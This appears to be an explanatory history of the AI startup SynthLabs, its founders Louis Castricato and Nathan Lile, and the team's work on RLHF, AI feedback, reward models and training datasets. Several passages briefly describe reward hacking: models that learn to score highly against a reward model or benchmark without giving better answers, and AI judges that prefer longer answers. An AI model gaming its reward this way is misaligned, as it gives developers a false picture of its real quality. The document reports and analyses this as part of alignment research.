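# SynthLabs: its founding, its founders Louis Castricato and Nathan Lile, and its history

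## EleutherAI, CarperAI and the founders' work before the company

SynthLabs is a US startup that works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers or users intend. More broadly, it works on training language models after they have learned to predict text. It came out of stealth in February 2024 with seed money from two venture funds. Metz (2024) reported in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* that the company began as a project inside EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research lab. Two of its three founders, Louis Castricato and Nathan Lile, worked on that project with Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director.

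EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. They wanted to build a public replica of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI then offered only to selected users. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by five participants including Castricato and Biderman, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership. Someone with an idea would start a project in the open, recruit helpers from among those following the discussion, and ask for time on shared computers once the work was making progress. The volunteers released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, each the largest publicly available English model of its type at the time. GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The group also released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte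 collection of training text, and a toolkit for testing models that many other labs adopted.

Phang and colleagues admitted that volunteers often drifted away from projects or delivered late. EleutherAI cited a similar problem when it became a nonprofit institute in early 2023, saying that most people could not do cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working full-time on research. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* listed Stability AI, the startup behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, among the funders. Stability AI also played a large part in the careers of both SynthLabs founders. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff.

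### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In 2022 some of EleutherAI's members formed CarperAI, a lab for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. The version CarperAI worked on has three steps.

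In supervised fine-tuning, developers start with a model trained only to predict the next word, and train it further on examples of good answers.

Next they collect preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a mark for the better one. Comparisons work better than marks out of ten because people use such scales differently. A second model, the reward model, learns from the pairs to give any answer a single score. Its usual training loss for a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is

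−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer pulls ahead of the rejected one.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that it scores higher. The algorithm maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, r(x, y) − λ·KL, where KL measures how far the language model's word probabilities have moved from those it started with, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, according to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a December 2022 guide that Castricato co-wrote, the language model can start producing gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

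Few groups outside large companies could do all this in 2022. Data, computing power and software were all obstacles. The guide put the need at around 50,000 labelled comparisons, which was likely more than an academic lab could afford, and well-written example answers cost even more. The only large public dataset of the kind for general language models came from Anthropic. PPO also has to hold the model being trained, a reference copy and a reward model of similar size in memory at once. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, recorded in February 2024, Castricato recalled that at 70 to 100 billion parameters his team typically used about 100 GPUs, the processors on which such models run. He also remembered TRL, an existing open library for the purpose, as abandoned and full of bugs when he first tried it.

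### trlX

Castricato and Alex Havrilla began trlX, CarperAI's open-source library for RLHF, as a modest change to TRL. They copied the code to add support for DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many GPUs, and planned to contribute the result back to TRL. Instead, they rewrote the whole library around EleutherAI's GPU cluster, then realised that other organisations with clusters could use it too. Castricato says that CarperAI grew out of the software, and that he and Havrilla weren't thinking of creating a lab when they started.

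CarperAI released trlX in October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and made RLHF famous. Interest in the code then surged among bloggers who wanted help with a model of 400 million parameters. But Castricato had designed trlX for companies with a thousand GPUs and an engineering team, and he was busy training a model a hundred times larger.

By December 2022 the library could handle models of about 33 billion parameters. A year later, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) described it in full in *trlX* and reported that it could handle models of 70 billion parameters and above. Much of their paper concerns ways to reduce the computing resources RLHF needs. In the Hydra design, the model in training and its reference copy share a block of frozen layers, so the computer stores those layers only once. On a simple sentiment task, about half the layers could stay frozen without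 lowering the reward. Another technique, LoRA, trains small add-on matrices instead of the full model; for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, it changed 0.03 percent of them and cut memory use to a third. The library also supports an alternative to PPO called implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which needs no reward model because it learns from a fixed set of answers that the team labelled +1 for preferred and −1 for rejected.

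To test the library, Havrilla and colleagues repeated two well-known experiments, OpenAI's on summarising Reddit posts and Anthropic's on helpful dialogue. Human judges compared each RLHF model with a model of the same size that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. On summaries, the judges preferred the PPO models of 6 and 20 billion parameters more than 70 percent of the time. On dialogue, PPO and ILQL each won at least 60 percent of comparisons at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. The team considered these rates comparable to those in the original work. The results are evidence that the library worked, but because the models were compared only with their own starting points, they give little evidence of how the models would have compared with OpenAI's. For models above 20 billion parameters, the paper reports only training speeds, not quality. trlX ran somewhat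 slower than a rival library, DeepSpeed-Chat, but the workloads differed, since DeepSpeed-Chat was training LoRA adapters and trlX was training a large share of the model itself.

Other labs had reported an "alignment tax", a fall in general ability after RLHF. Havrilla and colleagues traced most of it to supervised fine-tuning. The 20-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 0.259 to 0.041 after that step, but only to 0.227 when they skipped it and applied PPO directly.

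The other result is more relevant to SynthLabs' later work. In an appendix, the team tried to replace the human judges with AI models, an approach now called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When they used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to pick the more helpful of two answers, it agreed with the human choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for their own reward model trained on human data. They also tried labeling pairs without a judge, by assuming that a larger model's answer is always better than a smaller one's. A reward model trained on those pairs got more than 90 percent of similar pairs right, but only 61 percent of the human-labeled ones. So by 2023 Castricato's group had already tested synthetic preference data and measured how far it fell short of human data.

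### The open model that CarperAI planned

A week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced that it would build and give away a large language model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI had made such a model, InstructGPT, but outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's service. Under the plan, EleutherAI would train the model with Multi, a startup that automated office work. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Humanloop, which made software for adapting models to feedback, would help collect the human judgments, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face would host the result. Habib wrote in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT* that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that CarperAI would train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer.

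There is no sign that the partners ever released it. Two smaller projects came out under CarperAI's name in 2023, and each delivered part of the plan.

StableVicuna, released in April 2023, was trained with RLHF using trlX. Stability AI presented it as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained that way. But it had 13 billion parameters and was a further-trained version of Vicuna, which was based on Meta's LLaMA. The preference data came from three existing collections, with no mention of Scale AI or Humanloop. The model was also less open than the 2022 announcement had promised. Users had to obtain Meta's weights separately and add CarperAI's changes to them, and the training code never became public, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry.

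Stable Beluga 2, released in July 2023, was a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For a time it ranked first on Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. According to Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023), its makers used supervised fine-tuning on 600,000 synthetic examples. The announcement doesn't mention RLHF. The licence ruled out commercial use. By then, Meta's models had given developers a strong free starting point, which probably weakened the case for training a new model from scratch.

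### Whose lab CarperAI was

Writers at the time disagreed about who CarperAI belonged to. In October 2022 Phang and colleagues called it a research lab within EleutherAI, and CarperAI's own announcement named EleutherAI as its "parent org". Two press reports on the project, TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* and The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3*, described it the same way. Habib, who ran one of the project's partner companies, also wrote about it but called CarperAI a subsidiary of Stability AI. A few months later EleutherAI counted Castricato's group among three that had left to start their own organisations. By July 2023 Stability AI was referring to "its CarperAI lab".

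Castricato's account reconciles most of this. He told Interconnects that his group set up CarperAI while working on EleutherAI's cluster, and that it joined Stability AI shortly afterwards. His interviewer guessed that the lab joined for the promised computing power, but Castricato did not address this. His account suggests that both descriptions were right at different times, with some overlap in late 2022. An overlap would have been easy because EleutherAI had no formal membership to give up and Stability AI was already supporting it. The trlX paper is consistent with this, since three of its ten authors list both CarperAI and Stability AI as affiliations. EleutherAI's *Alignment* page still lists trlX among EleutherAI's releases. It remains unclear exactly when the lab moved and whether it was ever a separate legal entity.

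### Castricato and Lile up to 2023

Castricato came to RLHF through research on stories. *Towards a Model-Theoretic View of Narratives* (Castricato, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a formal framework for how information passes from a narrator to a reader. Castricato then worked on a model that learned from stories, about a million by his recollection, and editors' critiques of them. The model could rank passages much as human readers did. At first he thought critiques were useful only for evaluation. He tried PPO with them in 2021 and found that it "was not ready whatsoever". That failure led to the work on TRL, which in turn led to CarperAI.

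Two short accounts of Castricato's career give his next roles in different orders. Stewart and Dixit (2024), writing for Microsoft's venture fund M12 in *Why We Invested In Synth Labs*, said he co-founded CarperAI and was a research scientist at EleutherAI, and "later" became head of large language models at Stability AI. In *trlX*, a one-page abstract for a December 2023 workshop, Castricato (2023) listed research scientist at EleutherAI as his current post, and head of language models at Stability AI, team lead at CarperAI and doctoral student at Brown University as earlier roles.

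Castricato was at EleutherAI twice. Phang and colleagues listed him under EleutherAI and Brown in October 2022, before or around the time CarperAI joined Stability AI, and he told Interconnects that he left Stability AI in the summer of 2023 to return to EleutherAI because he missed writing code all day. Stewart and Dixit left out the return. They may also have attached the title "research scientist" to the wrong period, since EleutherAI was a volunteer group for most of his first stay and Castricato used the title for the months after his return. The workshop biography is more reliable on the order of events. It places his doctoral study in the past but does not indicate whether he finished the degree.

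Stewart and Dixit also credited Castricato with shipping Stable Beluga 2. Stability AI's announcement does not name him, but the date and the post he held are consistent with their claim. By February 2024 he had, by his own account, spent "six eight months" building what became SynthLabs' alignment platform. That puts the start of the work in the summer of 2023, around the time he returned to EleutherAI, and is consistent with Metz's report that the company began there as a project.

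Much less is documented about Lile. Stewart and Dixit wrote that he had been chief of staff at Stability AI and had led several enterprise projects there, but they had just invested in his company, and no independent account of the job has surfaced. The sources for his time at EleutherAI are Metz's report and Lile's own remark to McNulty (2024), in *Founders Feature*, that his and Castricato's work there had made the path to SynthLabs clear. He did not describe the work. Stewart and Dixit credited both founders with contributions to trlX, but its paper lists ten authors and Lile is not one of them. He may have helped in ways an author list does not show, such as management or work with partners. The sources give no dates for his time at Stability AI or EleutherAI.

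## The 2024 launch: founders, investors and the planned product

SynthLabs worked without publicity for several months before its launch in the last week of February 2024. Castricato recorded his interview with Interconnects on 27 February. Two days later Fortune ran Metz's story for Bloomberg, and on 12 March Stewart and Dixit explained on M12's website why their fund had invested. Almost all the public information about the company's original plans comes from these three sources, and most of it came from the founders or their investors. Metz had no stake in the company but quoted no customer or outside expert.

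### The founders and their adviser

Lile became chief executive and Castricato chief technology officer. The third founder, Francis deSouza, had run Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines. He resigned in June 2023 after a shareholder battle led by the investor Carl Icahn, according to Boyle (2023), in *Illumina CEO deSouza resigns following Icahn(ic) battle*. Before Illumina, he had been a president at the security company Symantec and had founded two companies, which Microsoft and Symantec bought.

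It is unclear when deSouza joined. Metz listed him as a founder on 29 February, but Stewart and Dixit wrote two weeks later that he "will be joining the team as a Co-Founder". Both could be right if he agreed to the role before the launch and started work afterwards. Metz did not count him among those who had worked on the EleutherAI project, so he probably had little part in starting SynthLabs. When he joined the board of the payroll company Deel in May 2024, its press release called him a co-founder of SynthLabs. None of these sources describes what he did at SynthLabs.

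He later became chief operating officer of Google Cloud and, in August 2026, chief executive of Scale AI, a leading seller of the human feedback that SynthLabs had hoped to replace. Scale AI's announcement (2026) summarised his career without mentioning SynthLabs. The omission is consistent with a short or part-time involvement, though companies often leave small ventures out of an executive's biography.

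Biderman, who was still running EleutherAI, had worked on the original project but became an adviser rather than a founder. Stewart and Dixit wrote that Biderman would "continue in lead advisory role", which implies that the arrangement predated their investment. Castricato told Interconnects that SynthLabs and EleutherAI were working very closely together, and that he valued the range of opinions at EleutherAI about what alignment should mean. Through SynthLabs, he had lent EleutherAI a server with H100s, then Nvidia's top GPUs, for a joint paper on steering a chatbot away from a topic. The launch accounts don't cover the terms on which a nonprofit's project became a company's, or whether EleutherAI or Biderman received shares.

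### When the company began

SynthLabs was most likely founded in 2023, but the evidence is indirect. Castricato recalls that work on the platform began that summer, but it may well have begun before the company existed. The loan of the server shows that SynthLabs had some resources before its launch, since Metz already called the joint paper "recent" in February 2024.

Metz also wrote that the company was taking on alignment "starting this month". This probably refers to the public launch, because the same story describes several months of earlier work on tools. The company certainly existed by February 2024, but its date of incorporation would need to be checked in a state company register.

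### The seed round

M12 and First Spark Ventures, the fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, led the seed round. Other investors may have joined, but the sources name none. SynthLabs declined to tell Metz how much it had raised, and Stewart and Dixit gave no figure either.

US startups often file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission after selling shares privately, and the notice normally includes the amount. A web search found no such notice for SynthLabs, but this shows little because some startups rely on exemptions that don't require one.

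Metz reported on 29 February 2024 that SynthLabs had already raised the money. McNulty, writing for M12 that December, dated the round to March, which is better read as the date of M12's announcement. McNulty mentions no further round. According to Stewart and Dixit, SynthLabs would use the seed money to hire, to continue its research on alignment, evaluation and synthetic data, and to launch a first product with "the right partners".

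### What SynthLabs planned to sell

Metz reported that SynthLabs would mainly build software, some of it open-source, to help companies make their AI systems act as intended. The software would steer and customise language models, particularly open ones, which companies can download and retrain. Castricato said the goal was to "democratize access" to easy-to-use tools that evaluate and align models automatically.

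Castricato described the planned platform in more detail to Interconnects. A customer would tell the platform what it needed from a model, for example that it was running a chatbot to sell airline tickets and had certain priorities. The platform would evaluate the model for that job and show where it failed. It would then train the model further, using the test results and the customer's comments, and repeat the process. Castricato mentioned Air Canada, which a tribunal had just ordered to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. He argued that ordinary benchmarks would never have caught that problem, but that an automated test designed around the airline's business might have.

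Stewart and Dixit instead described the target as "large, intensive models like GPT-4". OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so an outside company can retrain it only as far as OpenAI allows. Castricato said his platform trained models as well as testing them, so Metz's emphasis on open models is more plausible.

Castricato said that companies and researchers mean different things by alignment. He said a company wants a model that serves its business objectives and understands its culture, and wants to avoid legal trouble and public embarrassment. Lile told Metz that the early tools were meant to let customers "decide what alignment means for your business or your personal preferences". In this respect the product was closer to customisation than to research on keeping powerful AI under control.

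People disagree about how an AI should behave, and Castricato objected to a few very large labs deciding for everyone. He asked who was to say which of two safe opinions was better. Letting customers choose the values addresses this objection, but someone still has to decide what counts as safe, and a company's wishes can conflict with the interests of the people using its chatbot. For example, an airline might prefer a chatbot that is slow to mention refunds. The founders did not address that kind of conflict in their launch interviews.

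The other main selling point was that the platform would be "fully auditable". Castricato said customers wanted to know every step of the process, which at the time was mostly a series of "opaque boxes". Earlier in the same interview, however, he had described how hard these were to inspect. He had trained several models on the same RLHF dataset, each with a different random tenth of the data removed. The models behaved differently, but he found the differences extremely hard to measure and had almost no way of telling which missing examples had caused them.

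A platform could still provide part of the promised auditability by keeping a complete record of the data, tests and training runs behind a model, which would be useful to a bank or hospital that has to answer to a regulator. It could not have reliably told the customer why the model behaved as it did, because the science was well short of that.

### The market for feedback

Companies were already spending heavily in the market SynthLabs was entering. In Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, published three weeks before the launch, Nathan Lambert quoted a Forbes report that Scale AI's annualised revenue had reached $750 million in late 2023, up from about $250 million in early 2022. Demand for RLHF data had driven much of the growth. Meta had bought more than a million human comparisons for its Llama 2 models, which Lambert estimated had cost $6–10 million, or several dollars each.

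Lambert doubted that selling human judgments could become as profitable as selling software, because a supplier has to keep paying people as it grows. Reselling the same data to many customers would help, but RLHF often works best with comparisons between answers from the model being trained, which old data doesn't include. A supplier can have the new model answer the old prompts, but someone must then judge the new answers.

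An AI judge can do this at any time, which is much of its commercial appeal. Lambert suspected that good synthetic data would be at least 100 times cheaper than what Scale AI and its competitors sold, though he showed no calculation. He imagined companies charging a recurring fee to monitor a customer's model and retrain it when problems appeared. They could start by helping customers adapt open models, then expand into computing and deployment. He added that a friend was founding a startup in this area and would soon appear on his podcast. The friend was probably Castricato.

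Lambert also saw that such companies could fail if models became good enough without RLHF, or if free datasets covered the most common needs. He thought demand for personalised models would probably survive but might not support a billion dollars in revenue.

### M12's case for AI feedback

Stewart and Dixit based their case for SynthLabs on the weaknesses of human feedback. People who rate answers make mistakes, may act in bad faith, and disagree with each other. Collecting their ratings and retraining a model takes weeks to months, and a deployed model needs to be retrained repeatedly as its users and data change. Companies may also have to show sensitive data to the raters. SynthLabs would avoid these problems with RLAIF, which replaces the human raters with AI judges.

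M12 had a financial interest in this argument, and its note cites no study. The only cost it mentions is "several thousands of dollars", a small sum for a large company. Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 is much better evidence that human data is expensive, although few companies need as much data as Meta. The argument about time is stronger, since an AI judge can compare thousands of answers in the time it takes to recruit and instruct a team of raters.

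The argument about errors is only partly right. Suppose that a judge, human or AI, prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability q. With enough labels, the standard reward-model loss is lowest when

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = q.

So the reward model learns the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. If human raters all think y₁ is better but click the wrong button one time in five, q is 0.8, and y₁ still gets the higher score. But if an AI judge favors long answers and picks a longer, worse y₂ four times out of five, q is 0.2, and y₂ gets the higher score. More labels from the same judge won't correct this. AI feedback can therefore reduce random error while adding a systematic error that is harder to notice.

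Lambert said in his interview with Castricato that reward models matched GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers 70 to almost 80 percent of the time, but matched human choices only 60-something percent of the time. He thought this was because humans disagree with each other more than GPT-4 disagrees with itself. This makes GPT-4's labels easier to learn from, but not necessarily better. CarperAI's own test of an AI judge had suggested the same.

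Human raters can be systematically biased too. Castricato said that Anthropic's well-known preference dataset contained a great deal that would identify its writers as American and nothing that would identify anyone as South African. Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't remove this bias if the judge was trained on similar data. But an AI judge does make it cheaper to try different instructions, such as to apply a particular customer's rules, which was the more promising part of SynthLabs' idea.

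The privacy benefit depends on where the judge runs. No outside rater needs to see the data if a customer runs the judge on its own computers, but using a commercial model such as GPT-4 means sending the data to another company. OpenAI's models also caused practical difficulties. Lambert recalled that developers had worried about whether OpenAI's terms of service allowed them to train on its models' answers, and Castricato complained that OpenAI could patch a model within days and force him to redo his safety research results.

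Stewart and Dixit also listed reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without giving better answers, among the problems of RLHF. RLAIF has the same problem because the model still trains against an imperfect score. Castricato was wary of a more extreme version of RLAIF, in which a language model judges its own answers and trains on the results. He suspected "massive overfitting" to the benchmarks researchers used, though he expected such methods to do extremely well once the data became more varied. Variety was also Lambert's main concern, because it is hard to get a truly diverse set of prompts when language models write them, so human-made data kept an advantage there.

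*The Path Forward*, a blog post on synthetic alignment, warns that a judge's criteria can become outdated as language changes, but that the system's values may drift if it updates those criteria by itself. Stewart and Dixit had already said that deployed models become outdated, but they did not apply this point to the judge.

For these reasons, people still have to check the AI judge. In his own research, Castricato compared GPT-4's evaluations with human ones and relied on GPT-4 alone only if the two agreed. He thought such agreement could support claims only about cases close to those tested. RLAIF could save SynthLabs' customers most of the labelling, but they would still need some human judgments for each new kind of task.

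No released version, price or named customer has surfaced, so there is no public record of how well the platform did any of this. Stewart and Dixit did not name a customer, and neither did McNulty nine months later. The closest things to a release are persona-bench and genrm, two free research packages on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. They share their names with later SynthLabs research projects, but neither is the alignment service the company described at its launch. Persona-bench is a benchmark for testing how well models serve people with different values, and genrm concerns reward models that generate text.

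## What the company's papers and datasets show

SynthLabs published far more about its research than about its product. Castricato and Lile co-wrote four papers from the company's first year in public. In these papers, its work moves from controlling what a chatbot talks about to training models in mathematics.

### Keeping a chatbot off a topic

SynthLabs' first paper, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, by Castricato, Lile and colleagues, came out in February 2024, the month the company launched. It was the joint project with EleutherAI for which SynthLabs had lent a server. The paper studied language models' difficulty in following instructions not to mention a topic. Naming a forbidden topic in a chatbot's instructions can make the model more likely to bring it up, much as people who try not to think of a pink elephant end up thinking of one.

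The paper's example is a chatbot that helps British students apply to British universities. It is instructed not to mention American universities because it has no up-to-date information about them. When a student asks about applying to Stanford, the chatbot breaks this rule by replying that Stanford is an amazing school and asking which programmes interest the student. An AI model then criticises the reply for discussing an American university and writes a revision that apologises, declines to answer questions about American universities and offers help with British ones. The two replies form a preference pair, with the revision preferred and the original rejected. Nobody has to compare them, because the revision was written only to correct the original.

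The team called this Direct Principle Feedback (DPF). It is a shorter version of Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model learns from its own revised answers and then writes more answers for an AI judge to rank. DPF skips the ranking and gives developers more control over what the model learns, because a revision mainly changes the point at issue, while two answers sampled separately may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once.

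The pairs go straight into direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. With y₁ again as the preferred answer, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))]),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The loss shrinks as the revision becomes more likely relative to the original reply. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and the team chose a fairly high value, 0.5, because they wanted to change little else about the model.

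To make the training data, the team used GPT-4 to generate about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas, and checked them by hand. The team then used Stable Beluga 2 to write conversations that drifted from the permitted topic to the forbidden one, and to revise the final reply, which produced 162,000 conversations. The paper's bibliography credits the Stable Beluga models to Castricato and Dakota Mahan, later a SynthLabs researcher, among others, which supports M12's statement that Castricato had worked on them.

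According to a note on contributions, the most specific account of Lile's work in this period, Lile set up the computers, kept the cluster running while it generated data, and did some early evaluation. Castricato wrote the data-generation system and the training code. Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI trained the models, and Biderman advised. The other two authors came from Brown University and the chatbot company Character.AI.

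The team trained two open OpenHermes models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. Before training, the larger model mentioned the forbidden topic in 34 percent of test conversations, whether or not its instructions ruled the topic out. The smaller model mentioned it in 36 percent with the instruction and 33 percent without it. After training with DPF, the rates with the instruction fell to 15 percent for the larger model and 17 percent for the smaller, while their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. By comparison, GPT-4 mentioned the topic in 13 percent of conversations, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did so in 25 percent.

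GPT-4 graded the answers, but two of the authors also labelled 200 of them and agreed with GPT-4 at least 94 percent of the time. A bigger weakness is that the test conversations came from the same process as the training data, although they covered new pairs of topics. Real users may steer a conversation towards a forbidden topic in ways that this process never produced. The team also left avoiding whole categories to future work, even though their opening example, American universities, is a category.

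The method suited the product SynthLabs was about to announce, because each customer could set its own rule without retraining the model. The authors acknowledged that the method could also make censorship easier.

Telling a model what to avoid can still backfire. In *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026), a chatbot that questions physics students praised them more after its designers gave it a list of praise phrases to avoid. When they replaced the list with a general principle and a few permitted openings, 16 test replies contained no praise. Developers still use critique and revision to make training data. For *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a model with 405 billion parameters criticised and rewrote a smaller model's answers.

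### Serving people with different values

At the launch, Castricato had objected to a few large labs deciding how AI should behave for everyone. Castricato, Lile and colleagues took up this objection in *PERSONA*, published in July 2024. They argued that RLHF usually aims at an imagined "representative" user and so may reinforce majority opinions. Researchers had proposed ways to serve more varied users but had no good way to compare these methods. They couldn't call back the same people to judge every new model, so the team simulated people instead.

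Castricato and Lile's three co-authors, Rafael Rafailov, Jan-Philipp Fränken and Chelsea Finn, were at Stanford, and Rafailov and Finn had helped invent DPO. The group took demographic details from US census survey records, then added personality scores, core values and mannerisms. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle and removed contradictory combinations, leaving 1,586 synthetic personas.

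The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between real people and language models. The team kept 3,868 questions that seemed likely to divide opinion. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one, and the rewrite became the preferred answer in the pair. This is the same method as DPF, but with a persona's values in place of a rule about topics. The dataset has 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total, half for training and half for testing.

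When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 had written the rewrite specifically to please that persona. A test with people was more independent. Eighty online participants each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between answers to ten questions. The team compared their choices with the models' using Cohen's kappa,

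κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4 mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8 against the human participants. The paper is inconsistent about how it ranked, however, since the next paragraph puts Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large ahead of it.

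The human participants were also playing roles, so their agreement with GPT-4 shows that people and models make similar predictions about what a retired farmer, for example, would want from a chatbot. Retired farmers themselves might disagree with both. Castricato and colleagues warned that synthetic personas could perpetuate stereotypes, and that data about Americans might not apply elsewhere.

The team also built a benchmark, PERSONA Bench, in which a model writes an answer for a persona and a judge model assesses whether it still needs revision. Models given no information about the persona passed about 5 percent of the time. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question. When models had up to 16 attempts at each question, Llama 3 70B beat every OpenAI model in the test.

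The PERSONA paper appeared in the proceedings of COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025, according to the bibliography of *Prompts to Proxies* (2025). *PLURAL* (2026), a later global dataset for value alignment, is tied more closely to real opinions because it started from people's survey answers. In a test on India, this survey-based data worked better than preference data generated from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic personas unrelated to PERSONA. PERSONA falls between the two, since it combines real demographic records with invented opinions.

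### A reward model that reasons

The topic-avoidance tests and PERSONA both used GPT-4 as a judge. In *Generative Reward Models* (October 2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues measured how well an AI judge predicts preferences and tried to train a better one. Seven of the nine authors, including Rafailov, listed SynthLabs as an affiliation. Rafailov also listed Stanford, as did Fränken and Finn.

Ordinary reward models give each answer a single score, and their usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂:

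p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

If the scores are 2 and 1, for example, the probability is about 73 percent. Each score has to sum up everything good and bad about an answer, and it comes with no explanation.

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers together and writes which is better. It can give its verdict immediately or reason in words first. To train the reasoning version, the team had Llama 3.1 8B write judgements of answer pairs that already had preference labels. They then used DPO to make reasoning that ended in the right verdict more likely than reasoning that ended in the wrong one. Training only on the correct judgements barely improved the model on general questions, so the incorrect ones were apparently needed too.

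In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer answer because it was more detailed. The trained judge chose the shorter one because the user had asked for two animals. The untrained judge's mistake is an example of the systematic error that AI feedback can introduce.

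The team trained judges on one dataset of general questions and another of reasoning problems, then tested the judges on unseen examples from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. The last column covers only RewardBench's reasoning questions.

| Judge | General, same dataset | General, RewardBench | Reasoning, same dataset | Reasoning, RewardBench |
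|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 73–74 | below 78.9 | about 94 | below 50 |
| Untrained model that reasons | 67.8 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Trained model that reasons | 73.9 | 81.9 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

The Bradley-Terry model did very well on familiar reasoning problems but worse than chance on unfamiliar ones, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. The trained reasoning judge was slightly less accurate on familiar problems but kept most of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A trained judge that gave its verdict without reasoning scored only 70.8 percent on the unfamiliar problems.

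These results weaken the case M12 made for AI feedback seven months earlier. An off-the-shelf AI judge scored about 6 points lower than a conventional reward model on familiar general questions and about 25 points lower on familiar reasoning problems. SynthLabs' method closed most of that gap, but it needed tens of thousands of labelled pairs and used more computing power. The reasoning judges' scores come from a majority vote over 32 written judgements per comparison.

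Mahan and colleagues described their judge as matching human preferences, but the labels in the general dataset, UltraFeedback, came from an AI model. For that dataset, the experiment mainly shows that a small model can learn another model's preferences. The team left reward hacking to future work, so they didn't test how well the judge would work when a language model trained against it.

Generative reward models have since become common. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes using one to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the reward model rated it at least as good as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that reward models that reason were more accurate than those that only give a verdict, at every model size tested. But generative reward models often fail on long texts, according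 to *LongRM* (2025).

Single-score models also remain competitive. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared open reward models on five benchmarks. A single-score (Bradley-Terry) model averaged 76.5 percent, ahead of all six generative models from other groups, though the paper's own generative model reached 79.4 percent.

### Big-Math

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with it and return a reward of 1 or 0, so no judge is needed. Interest in this kind of training grew quickly after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning. But researchers lacked suitable problems. The two collections they used most, GSM8K and MATH, held about 8,000 and 12,000 problems.

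In January 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues) announced a project to gather more than a million problems with checkable answers. The dataset that came out the next month, *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), had 251,122 problems, about a quarter of that number, and was free to download. Six of the paper's eleven authors worked at SynthLabs, including both founders. The other five were at Stanford, though one of them, Rafailov, had done the work while at SynthLabs.

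The team wanted problems with a single correct answer that a model can't easily guess, in the form of a number or formula that a program can check. Guessable answers are harmful because reinforcement learning rewards the whole attempt. A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and training will then reinforce whatever faulty reasoning came before the lucky guess.

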